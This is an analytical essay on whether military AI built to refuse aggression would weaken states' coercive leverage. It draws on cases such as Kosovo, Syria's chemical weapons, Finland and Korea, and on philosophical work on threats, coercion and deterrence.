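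Milosevic gave way on 3 June, after ten weeks of bombing. In Hosmer's account, Milosevic mainly feared the bombing still to come. Serb leaders believed NATO was about to destroy all the country's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories. A long power cut would have threatened heating in three-quarters of Serbian homes the following winter. The damage to his army hardly mattered, although NATO used most of its weapons on military targets. A ground invasion probably worried him less than the bombing, because NATO would have needed two or three months to assemble troops.

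Other things helped persuade Milosevic to settle. Russia, which he had counted on, endorsed NATO's main demands. The final terms were also easier to accept in some ways, since they allowed NATO troops only into Kosovo instead of all Yugoslavia and no longer mentioned a referendum. Hosmer admits that, without Serbian records, any account of Milosevic's reasoning is somewhat speculative.

One of Hosmer's findings is awkward for supporters of the constraint. Serb leaders thought NATO was free to destroy whatever it liked, while NATO's commanders complained that their governments would not let them hit some targets. Hosmer thinks the war might have lasted longer if Milosevic had understood how restricted NATO was. If NATO had relied on AI that everyone knew would refuse some operations, Milosevic would have had a better idea of those limits.

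NATO would have kept some of its leverage in 1999 even if military AI had refused to help with the Kosovo campaign. Human staffs planned that campaign without today's AI, and even a slower one could have frightened Belgrade. Designers could let a system help stop mass killing without the UN Security Council's permission, but governments with worse motives would then use the exception too. In 2022, Vladimir Putin justified his invasion of Ukraine partly by accusing its government of genocide.

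### Syria in 2013

In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". Deterrence failed a year later, when Syrian forces attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin. Obama then argued for a limited strike. Before he ordered one, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its weapons, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed. The plan set a mid-2014 deadline for destroying them, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2118, according to the Arms Control Association.

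Syria gave up much of its chemical weapons stockpile, which *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (Bowen, Knopf and Moran, 2020) calls a "partial success" for compellence. Assad kept some of his weapons and later used chemical weapons again, and the United States bombed Syria in response in 2017 and 2018. Assad fell from power in late 2024. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, reported that in September the new government was working with inspectors to destroy weapons that Assad's government had never declared. The inspectors have confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, according to *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

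It is less clear that the American threat produced the deal. Assad told Russian television that Russia's proposal had decided the matter and that American threats had no influence, according to a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews. But if he had given way to a threat, he would have had reason to deny it. In *Assumption #2*, a paper on American coercion, Borghard (2021) also doubts that the threat worked, and attributes Obama's decision not to strike to domestic and international politics. Those politics do not explain why Assad disarmed.

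According to a review by Quillen (2026), *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a later book on the case by Bowen, Knopf and Moran gives much of the credit to Russia, whose backing made Assad confident that he could disarm and stay in power. Obama could not offer that assurance convincingly because he had called for Assad to go, and NATO had recently helped to overthrow Qaddafi, who had given up his own weapons programmes. Most plausibly, the threat gave Moscow and Damascus a reason to act quickly, and Russia's assurance made the deal acceptable.

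An anti-aggression constraint would have barely weakened this threat, because human crews could have fired the missiles. It would have mattered more if the United States had threatened Assad's hold on power, which the three scholars argue would have deterred him better because he cared about little else. Overthrowing a government takes a much larger operation than a missile strike, and the legal case for it would have been weaker still.

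Quillen warns against relying too much on this explanation. The scholars can attribute each outcome to Assad's motives, the credibility of the threat or the assurance, whichever fits best. They also argue that Assad used sarin when he felt most threatened, but he did not use it in 2024 as his enemies closed in on Damascus.

Kosovo and Syria are also among the better results. In Borghard's survey of American threats since the Cold War, the target defied nearly every one and the United States then used force. Her survey slightly understates how often threats work, because she starts mostly from military interventions, and a successful threat can make an intervention unnecessary. But the wider record of compellent threats is also poor.

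### Threatening the rival somewhere else

A state whose AI refuses aggression can reject a rival's demand and fight back if attacked, but it can't always respond by threatening the rival somewhere the rival is weaker.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would move against West Berlin. The Soviet Union could hardly defend Cuba, thousands of miles from its own ports, but it had large forces all around Berlin. Seizing the city would have been aggression, and a Soviet army that depended on constrained AI could not have credibly threatened it. Kennedy would then have had one less reason not to bomb Cuba, and the bombing might itself have been aggression. In such a case, constraining only one side could make war more likely.

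The constrained state keeps more options than this example suggests. Once a rival has attacked, the right of self-defence extends beyond the place of the attack. If a neighbour invades the state's island, the system could help sink the neighbour's warships in another sea or bomb the bases that supply the invasion, as long as this was necessary and proportionate. But it would refuse to help seize and keep one of the neighbour's ports.

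Better defences can sometimes make up for the lost threat. Suppose a rival values a state's island at 30, has a 40% chance of taking it and would lose 10 in the war. Attacking is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10, or 2, so the rival attacks. A threat to seize a port might add 3 to the rival's expected losses and so deter it. The state could also deter it by strengthening the island until the rival's chance of taking it fell to 30%, because 0.3 × 30 − 10 is −1. But the state might not be able to afford that, or the island might be too close to the rival's coast to defend.

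The rival can also apply pressure without an armed attack. Chinese coastguard ships have repeatedly used water cannon against Philippine boats in the South China Sea. A constrained Philippine system could help escort the boats, document what happened and ask allies for support, but it should not help plan a retaliatory missile strike on a distant Chinese port. The Philippines would be unwise to threaten such a strike, because China could do far more damage in reply. The states that most need to threaten retaliation elsewhere are often too weak to do so, and two evenly matched rivals with interests in many places would lose more by giving up such threats.

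Autonomous weapons may increase the advantage of an unconstrained rival. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) share Sterbenz and Trager's expectation that these weapons will make threats more credible, but don't test it. If they are right, the constrained state would face more threats and would need autonomous defences, which the constraint allows, to resist them.

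### Force that nobody mentions

After 1945 Finland remained a democracy, but it stayed out of NATO, and its politicians and newspapers took care not to offend Moscow. The Soviet Union seldom had to make threats, because Finns remembered the invasion of 1939. If the Soviet army had depended on AI that was known to refuse aggression, Finland could have been much bolder.

This kind of influence, which the datasets of threats miss, may be a great power's largest loss. The unspoken possibility of force also matters in negotiations about weapons. Borghard notes that under Obama and in Trump's first term, the fallback if talks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes failed was preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a danger that might arise much later. On most readings, the right of self-defence doesn't cover such an attack, so an AI known to refuse aggression would weaken the negotiators'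 position even if nobody mentioned attacking.

However, neighbours who fear an attack also arm themselves and look for allies. Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine convinced most Finns that staying out no longer kept them safe. Borghard expects other states to hedge against American power as its military lead shrinks, and suggests that American dominance pushes rivals towards weapons such as cyberattacks, to which the United States is more exposed. Nobody can say whether the quiet deference that fear produces is worth more than the resistance it provokes.

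Much unspoken influence also comes from a great power's ability to withhold loans, close its markets or stop protecting an ally. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United States refused to help support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. This compellence worked against a nuclear-armed ally without a threat of force. An anti-aggression constraint would not restrict any of these forms of pressure.

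States can also offer rewards. Pauly (2025) reports in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that scholars generally find rewards improve the chances of a deal, even though offering them may look weak. In August 2013 the United States offered to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium, which sped up the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran was also under heavy sanctions and had reason to fear an attack. A 1994 agreement with North Korea was less successful. The United States was slow to provide the reactors it had promised in return for a freeze on plutonium production, and North Korea cheated anyway.

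These substitutes work best on governments that trade a lot or depend on foreign protection. Milosevic was also under sanctions in 1999, but they had not been enough to make him give way over Kosovo. Sanctions also work too slowly to help people who are already being driven from their homes.

A state could also make threats with forces that don't rely on AI, but the more it automates, the less those forces can do by themselves. Keeping a large human-crewed force to threaten its neighbours would also defeat much of the purpose of the constraint.

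### Whether rivals would see weakness

A rival that learns a state's AI will not attack may conclude that the state has lost its nerve and test whether it will defend itself. American leaders have often worried about this. *Fighting for Credibility*, an article on America's reputation for resolve, describes how Obama and his officials argued in 2013 that striking Syria would protect both the credibility of his warning and the ban on chemical weapons. After the 2017 strike, Senator Tom Cotton said the world could now see that Trump did not share Obama's reluctance to use force.

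Syria gives this worry some support. According to the book that Quillen reviewed, Assad returned to using chemical weapons because he believed the danger of an American strike had fallen after Obama left office. Trump's talk of fighting the Islamic State may have reassured Assad too much.

But Assad's judgement was about a particular threat, to punish him for what he did inside Syria. It doesn't follow that he, or anyone else, came to doubt that the United States would defend its own territory or its allies. When a leader backs down in a crisis, others have to guess what else he would give up, but a published constraint on military AI can specify that the AI will help fully against an invasion and won't help start one.

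A rival would probably exploit uncertainty about whether a use of force counts as defence or aggression. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia, and at first denied that they were Russian. If a system refused to act until it was sure who had attacked, a rival would have good reason to create confusion. Designers could reduce this danger by letting the system help remove armed intruders from the state's own recognised territory before it knew who had sent them. They could reserve the harder legal judgement for operations across the border.

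Giving up some compellent threats may even strengthen deterrence. Pauly argues this about Korea, where the United States and South Korea want to deter a North Korean attack and also want the North to give up its nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on an implied promise to leave North Korea alone unless it attacks. A threat to hurt the North unless it disarms contradicts that promise, which gives its leaders less reason not to attack.

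Military preparations can make this worse. The United States can strike deep inside North Korea, and South Korea is building its own conventional forces for a first strike. Pauly is particularly worried about displays of the ability to kill the North's leaders, because they give Kim Jong Un a reason to strike first in a crisis, or to authorise his officers in advance to launch if he is killed. A North Korean law from 2022 mentions "automatic" procedures for using nuclear weapons, which may refer to such an arrangement.

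Pauly proposes setting aside talk of denuclearisation for now and reviving parts of a 2018 agreement that kept the two Korean armies further apart. He accepts that this is controversial, since North Korea's arsenal is illegal and endangers efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also warns that if the North did not reciprocate, relations would be more likely to worsen than to stabilise.

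The argument is theoretical and hard to test, but it seems right about the basic conflict between the two aims. An anti-aggression constraint would help by making a surprise attack to disarm the North harder, though Washington could still demand disarmament and back the demand with sanctions. The constraint could also interfere with South Korea's plan to strike first if a nuclear attack appears imminent, which Seoul considers defensive. Lawyers disagree about when such a strike is legal, but if a system always waited for the first missile to land, a great many people could die.

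### Non-offensive defence

Europeans had a similar argument in the 1980s. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact both had armies that could attack, and both described them as defensive. Supporters of non-offensive defence, many of them peace researchers in West Germany and Denmark, wanted armies that could stop an invasion but not carry one out. Horst Afheldt, a West German, proposed covering the country with small infantry units armed with anti-tank missiles, each defending an area it knew well. These units could not have invaded anyone, and they would have been too scattered to make good targets for nuclear weapons.

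The Danish researcher Anders Boserup expressed the aim as two conditions. If D is a side's strength when it defends and O its strength when it attacks, then

D(West) > O(East) and D(East) > O(West)

When both conditions hold, each side can defeat an attack by the other, so neither gains by striking first. Either side can also increase its D without frightening the other. Ordinary tanks and bombers increase both D and O, so each side's attempt to make itself safer tends to alarm the other. Proponents claimed that defensive armies would slow the arms race and make crises less dangerous.

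Critics replied that a force unable to counter-attack cannot make an aggressor stop. An invader that stalls after thirty miles can dig in and keep what it holds. It also knows that its own country is safe, so it risks only the troops it sends. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in the early 1980s that NATO should threaten to answer a Soviet attack with an offensive into Eastern Europe, partly because a purely defensive strategy let Moscow decide how much to risk. Some later West German designs partly addressed the critics' objection by adding armoured units that could counter-attack, but only within a network of prepared positions on West German soil.

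In 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and make the remaining forces there more defensive. The Cold War ended before anyone could see how two fully defensive alliances would behave.

An anti-aggression constraint limits what a state may use its forces for, not what equipment they may have, so the critics' main objection doesn't apply to it. A constrained army can have tanks, bombers and landing ships, and it can strike back across an invader's border. The state therefore keeps the threat that Huntington thought a purely defensive army would lack.

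However, a state's peaceful intentions are much harder to see when its army is limited by software rather than by equipment. Other states can count tanks by satellite, and a state that has none needs years to build them. The neighbours of an army constrained by software see as many tanks as before and have to trust the software, which the government might alter in secret. An equipment limit also works without any legal judgement, because infantry with anti-tank missiles and no vehicles can't invade anyone, even if their government has lied to them about who started the war.

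A constrained army's right to counter-attack may also weaken with time. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain recaptured them that June. A well-designed system would have helped Britain, because the invasion was recent and Britain was plainly responding to it. But Argentina said it was recovering islands Britain had taken in 1833, and a system that accepted grievances that old would have helped Argentina with its landing.

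Some cases in between are much harder. In 2020 Azerbaijan fought a six-week war to recover land that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. Lawyers still disagree about whether self-defence covers such a war after a ceasefire of 26 years. A system that refused to fight such wars would deprive its owner of the best means of compelling an occupier to leave, but allowing them could restart many old wars. A fixed time limit of, say, ten years would be easier to apply, but every occupier would know how long it had to hold the land.

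### Who would lose most

The loss of leverage would be largest for a powerful state that often uses force far from home without Security Council authorization and relies on AI for its large operations. The United States, the obvious example, would find it harder to threaten a long bombing campaign like the one over Kosovo, or to conduct nuclear talks under an implied threat of preventive war. A large state whose weaker neighbours quietly defer to it would also lose a lot, although nobody could measure how much.

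Some smaller states would have good reason to object too. A state whose land a rival has occupied for decades might lose its only serious means of recovering that land. Another that can't defend its coastline or border might depend on threatening to hurt a stronger rival somewhere else. These states would have to rely on allies to make up for the lost leverage.

A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would lose little if it has strong defences and reliable allies. It would also lose little in disputes over trade, debts or fishing, where economic pressure is usually more suitable than a threat to invade. It would lose even less soon after an invasion, because the AI would help drive the invader out, or when it threatens only to fire a few missiles, which human crews can do without the AI.

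## Whether less coercion is a moral gain

A state that can't frighten its neighbour into handing over an island has lost leverage, but it had no right to the island in the first place. Supporters of an anti-aggression constraint can generalise the point:

1. The constraint removes only the leverage that comes from threatening aggression.
2. Threatening aggression is wrong, because committing it would be wrong.
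3. No state is entitled to leverage that depends on wrongful threats.

So a constrained state loses nothing it was entitled to.

Whether the constraint removes only this leverage is an empirical question. It removes more if the system often mistakes lawful operations for aggression. The conclusion also does not show that a state has no right to what it demands. If its neighbour owes it money, the state is entitled to the money, though not to invade to collect it. The argument also leaves out third parties. If an unlawful threat would have stopped a massacre, the victims are worse off without it, and they had a right to their lives.

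### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern philosophers mostly start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In Nozick's account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that some action will have a bad consequence, if the other then avoids the action partly for that reason. But a shopkeeper who gives bread only to people who pay also attaches a consequence to not paying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick separated threats from offers like the shopkeeper's by comparing each proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the other person worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not.

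"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so the proposal is a threat, because the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

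States can create the same ambiguity. A state that raids its neighbour's coast every spring might promise to stop in return for an island. If past behaviour sets the baseline, the raider is making an offer, which looks more generous the more often it has raided. That is a good reason to use a moral baseline instead. Under a moral baseline, the proposal is a threat, because the neighbour is entitled to both its island and a coast free of raids.

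The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines coercion partly in terms of rights. A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose a foreign government tells a ruler to stop massacring civilians or lose the troops who are doing it. The ruler has no right to continue and has arguably lost any right to keep those troops safe from attack, so the foreign government may not be coercing the ruler by Wertheimer's test.

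Other philosophers find this odd. As Kiener describes their view in *Coercion*, a robber who demands money at gunpoint and a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon both coerce, though only the robber does wrong. Schelling's usage is similar. On this broader definition, less coercion is not automatically good, because some of the lost coercion may have been justified.

A just demand does not justify every threat used to enforce it. If the foreign government threatens to bomb the ruler's capital, most of the people it threatens have massacred nobody. Philosophers' examples usually have one coercer and one target, which hides this problem. Farrell (2022), in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases some deterrent violence on the same ground as self-defence, which is that the wrongdoer has knowingly forced someone else to choose between harming him and suffering harm. If that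 argument extends to outsiders who defend the victims, it could justify threatening the soldiers who carry out the massacre, but it gives no reason to threaten the city.

### Treaties signed under threat

International law also voids some coerced agreements. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that a state obtained by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter's principles. If the neighbour signs away its island to avoid an unlawful invasion, the treaty does not transfer the island. The Convention came into force on 27 January 1980 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980).

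Article 52 does not void every treaty signed under pressure. An invader's promise to withdraw is valid even if the invader signed only because its victim was lawfully threatening to drive it out. The article also does not void a treaty that a state obtained by threatening sanctions, because it covers only force.

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of military threats, describes how Western warships threatened to shell East Asian ports until local rulers signed treaties giving Westerners special legal rights. It says that states tend to break such agreements at the first opportunity, so the stronger side must keep renewing its threats. This makes unlawful leverage less valuable than it appears, though a state with troops on the island may not care much whether its treaty is valid.

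The rule is less attractive when the demand is to stop a massacre. If outside governments unlawfully threaten force to make a ruler sign an agreement to withdraw his troops, and he signs, the agreement is void under a strict reading of Article 52. The Security Council can then impose similar terms itself, as it did over Kosovo, but only if no permanent member vetoes them.

### Whether it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do

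The argument about entitlement assumes that if an attack would be wrong, so is the threat to make it. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, distinguishes this principle from the narrower one that it is wrong to *intend* what it would be wrong to do. A bluffer violates only the broader principle.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, attacked the principle about intentions. He imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. Kavka called this a Special Deterrent Situation, which requires four things:

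- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people, since a bluff would probably fail, or it can't prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
- The intention would very likely prevent that act.
- Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is similar to the other or smaller.
- If the threat failed, the moral reasons against carrying it out would be conclusive.

Kavka argued that in such a case it is right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one also affects what someone else does. Kavka called such intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they work, the defender never has to carry out the intended retaliation.

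The demand for the neighbour's island fails the first condition because the neighbour is not about to do anything terrible. The only unjust act that might happen is the invasion itself. Most threats to gain land or change another state's policies fail for the same reason.

A threat meant to stop a massacre comes closer, but it is seldom "very likely" to work, since most compellent threats fail. Even a successful threat may not prevent the wrongful act, because the compeller often has to start doing harm first.

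A simple calculation shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose a massacre will kill L people unless a threat stops it. The threatened bombing would kill S innocent people and save nobody, which is why carrying it out would be wrong. If the threat works with probability p, and the government carries it out whenever it fails, the average death toll is (1 − p) × (L + S). This is lower than L only if

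p > S / (L + S)

If the bombing would kill as many people as the massacre, the threat has to work more than half the time. If it works only a third of the time, the bombing must kill fewer than half as many. Kavka's argument requires much better odds, because he assumes a very large expected benefit and only a small risk of committing the evil act.

Kavka's challenge therefore helps to justify few compellent threats. The philosopher David Lewis, who largely agreed with him, notes in *Devil's Bargains* that even most deterrence doesn't raise the paradox. Bombing that would stop the massacre without unacceptable harm might not be wrong. In that case, the principle about wrongful threats doesn't rule out threatening it, though the UN Charter still may.

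McMahan also rejects the focus on intentions for another reason. He imagines two nuclear-armed countries, Sinceria, whose leaders intend to retaliate if attacked, and Incertia, whose leaders have deliberately not decided. Incertia's enemies sense its doubt and are more likely to attack. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance of being attacked and would retaliate half the time. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons (5% against 1%), although only Sinceria has the supposedly wicked intention.

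McMahan concludes that threatening to do something wrong is itself wrong mainly because of the risk of carrying out the threat. He holds that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk acting wrongly, though very good consequences can outweigh this. This principle counts strongly against compellence. If a threat has a one-in-three chance of success, there is a two-in-three chance that the government will have to back down or do something wrong.

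### Helping with a threat the machine would not carry out

Suppose officials ask an AI system to help word a threat to bomb the ruler's capital, but the system would refuse to help with the bombing itself. McMahan describes a similar case. A head of state who would never use nuclear weapons has sole control of them and can hide this unwillingness from everyone. McMahan thinks this leader would have a duty to bluff, because the bluff would protect millions of people without any risk of nuclear use.

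McMahan thinks no real nuclear deterrent works this way, because each one needs a long chain of command staffed by people willing to fire. A force would come closer if it could not attack without its AI and the AI refused to take part. Its officers might sincerely intend to carry out a threat to bomb, but the bombing would not happen. By McMahan's principle, the refusal makes the threat less objectionable, which gives designers some reason to let the system help word the threat.

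The same reasoning does not excuse the ultimatum over the island, just as an unloaded gun does not excuse a robbery. The neighbour would lose its territory whether the threat was sincere or a bluff, so a system that can recognise such an ultimatum should refuse to help with it.

Even in the massacre case, the conditions for an acceptable bluff are hard to meet. The system should tell its operators that it won't help with the attack, or they may base their policy on a threat they can't carry out. The ruler must not learn of the refusal, which rules out publishing the constraint to reassure other states. If human crews could bomb the city anyway, the threat still carries the risk that worried McMahan. A system could rarely confirm that these conditions hold, so a plain rule against helping with unlawful threats is probably better.

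Kavka's paper poses a more serious problem for the constraint. He argues that a rational and morally good person can't sincerely intend to do something they know to be wrong. To make the threat credible, such a person would have to deliberately become worse, or hand the decision to someone vengeful or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Kavka adds that a person who is already partly corrupt may sometimes do wrong by reforming, if their corrupt intention is all that prevents a disaster.

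If that is right, installing an anti-aggression constraint could sometimes be wrong. When a state's readiness to use unlawful force is preventing something much worse, installing the constraint would give up that protection for the sake of the state's own good conduct. Few states can be confident that they are in this position, though many governments would like to believe it.

### Limited force and the fear of escalation

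Some philosophers think that small uses of force need their own moral rules. The political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished full-scale war from measures such as no-fly zones and pinpoint missile strikes, and called the ethics of these measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of force. They are still legally acts of war, but Walzer thought it was common sense that they are very different from an invasion.

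Brunstetter and Braun developed the idea in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013). They argue that limited strikes put fewer soldiers and civilians at risk and have more predictable effects than war, so a threat to human rights may justify a strike where it would not justify an invasion. They adapt the traditional tests for a just war and add one, the probability of escalation, under which a government should not use limited force that is likely to grow into a war.

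Even a small chance of escalation can determine whether less coercion is a moral gain. Suppose a missile strike would kill 20 people and has a 5% chance of starting a war that would kill 10,000. The expected toll is about 520, nearly all of it from the war. A government that ignores the risk of war will badly underestimate the danger.

Brunstetter and Braun also worry that weapons that make force cheap and precise may tempt governments to use it more often, and may leave weak states at the mercy of strong ones. They report a sixfold increase in American drone strikes in Pakistan under President Obama. The programme first targeted senior militants, and later also people whose behaviour merely looked suspicious. Because strikes were an alternative to war, officials could treat them as the default and stop asking whether they were a last resort.

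The philosopher Helen Frowe argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the ordinary principles for judging war, properly understood, already cover small uses of force. Christian Nikolaus Braun, in *But Is It Good Enough?*, accepts limited force as a legitimate tool but wants governments to also work toward a just peace, so that they need such force less often. Otherwise a state could keep carrying out small strikes indefinitely.

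If the case for limited force is sound, a system that follows the UN Charter strictly would refuse to help with some strikes that are morally right. This drawback is limited because human crews can carry out small strikes without AI. The case for force is also much weaker for long bombing campaigns, where the system's refusal would matter more.

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) mostly rejects the hope that AI will be good at estimating the risk of escalation. Renic fears that such systems will give leaders false confidence and encourage action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender before authorising a strike.

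Better predictions would not answer all of Renic's objections. He argues that AI would surely have predicted NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011. But leaders also had to decide whether a victory followed by the country's political collapse would count as success, and that is a moral and political judgement. Renic wants decisions about force to include slack, meaning time for people to weigh legal, political and moral considerations.

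An AI that refuses could provide some of that slack, since officials would have to stop and find another way to proceed. But Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that people tend to defer to computer-generated recommendations, and that leaders may let machines take over responsibility for going to war. If a system is built to refuse aggression, officials could come to treat its help as proof that an attack is justified. Yet a system that screens only for aggression would also help with lawful wars that are foolish or cruel.

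### Threats that prevent wars

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* points out that a threat does no direct physical harm by itself and can open the way to a compromise. A state that can't threaten may have to choose between fighting and giving up. If a threat would have worked, taking it away could lead to more deaths.

The best reply is that an unlawful threat usually averts a war that the threatening state would itself have started, just as a robber who takes a wallet without firing averts a shooting he would have committed. The constraint on military AI obstructs the invasion as well as the threat, but it still allows threats that prevent other states' wars by promising to defend the victims.

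However, the reply is weaker if the constraint stops only some attacks, because extortion can then fail more often while war becomes more likely. In the earlier example, the neighbour hands over its island because it expects a 60% chance of invasion if it refuses and 20% if it complies. If a constraint cuts these risks to 10% and 5%, the neighbour keeps the island and its risk of invasion falls from 20% to 10%. But if human crews could still carry out half the attacks, the risks fall only to 30% and 10%. The neighbour still keeps the island, but its risk of invasion rises from 20% to 30%.

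How much an attack depends on AI is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between armies. The value of a peace gained by submission depends on moral judgment. In 1939 the Baltic states secured a short peace by accepting Soviet demands, while Finland refused and fought. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will judge these choices differently from someone who also values self-government.

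### Leaving coercion to the worst states

Governments that would accept an anti-aggression constraint are probably the least likely to commit aggression. If they alone give up unlawful threats, ruthless governments keep theirs. The total amount of coercion might hardly fall, and a larger share of it would serve bad ends.

Supporters can reply that a constrained state can still promise to defend any country a ruthless state threatens, and that this promise is usually a better response than making an unlawful threat in return.

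Renouncing unlawful intervention could harm people whose own government is killing them. If the more decent states renounce it, the states still prepared to intervene without permission are the ones least likely to do it for the victims' sake. When rivals have interests in several regions, an unlawful threat in one sometimes deters an attack in another, so giving up such threats could also make some attacks more likely.

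Nobody knows how often unlawful threats by decent governments protect people in these ways, or whether one state's restraint would encourage others to copy it. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement, but some of it would remain. McMahan distinguishes a duty not to use nuclear weapons oneself from a duty to prevent anyone from using them. People who give more weight to the first kind of duty will accept the constraint even if rivals take advantage of it. Others will share Kavka's suspicion of someone who lets a disaster happen to avoid doing wrong themselves, and will ask how many people died as a result.

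### A law that protects bad governments

The UN Charter protects a state's territory however its government behaves. A government that massacres its own citizens may have no moral claim to be left alone, but other states still need a legal ground for attacking it, and a permanent member of the Security Council can block authorisation. In such cases the legal baseline differs from the moral one, so a system trained on the law would refuse to help with some threats that would wrong nobody, with the doubtful exception of the ruler.

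The reply is that a just cause does not by itself give a government the authority to use force. Thibault, in *The Troublesome Ethics of Jus ad Vim*, quotes the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's remark that being right and strong "does not give you the right of the stronger". Kant held that the state may coerce people to stop them from violating others' rights, but also that nobody's rights were secure without a common judge. Police officers act under laws and answer to courts, while a government that appoints itself to police its neighbours usually does neither. Another government could then claim the same role by lying about a massacre it says it must stop.

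This is a good argument for a general rule, but under that rule some people will die because a permanent member used its veto. The same rule protects other people from invasions launched on false pretences. Whether it is justified despite those deaths depends partly on how often governments would abuse an exception for rescue, which historians can study. It also depends on whether force needs a common authority even when the facts are clear and a rescue would succeed, and people who agree on every historical case could still disagree about that.

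Designers could avoid part of the dispute by building a system that refuses only conquest, meaning attacks meant to seize territory or rule another people. Such a system would still refuse to help take the neighbour's island, but it would allow a rescue. However, it would also help bomb a neighbour into changing its trade policy, and a government planning a conquest would have a strong incentive to call it a rescue.
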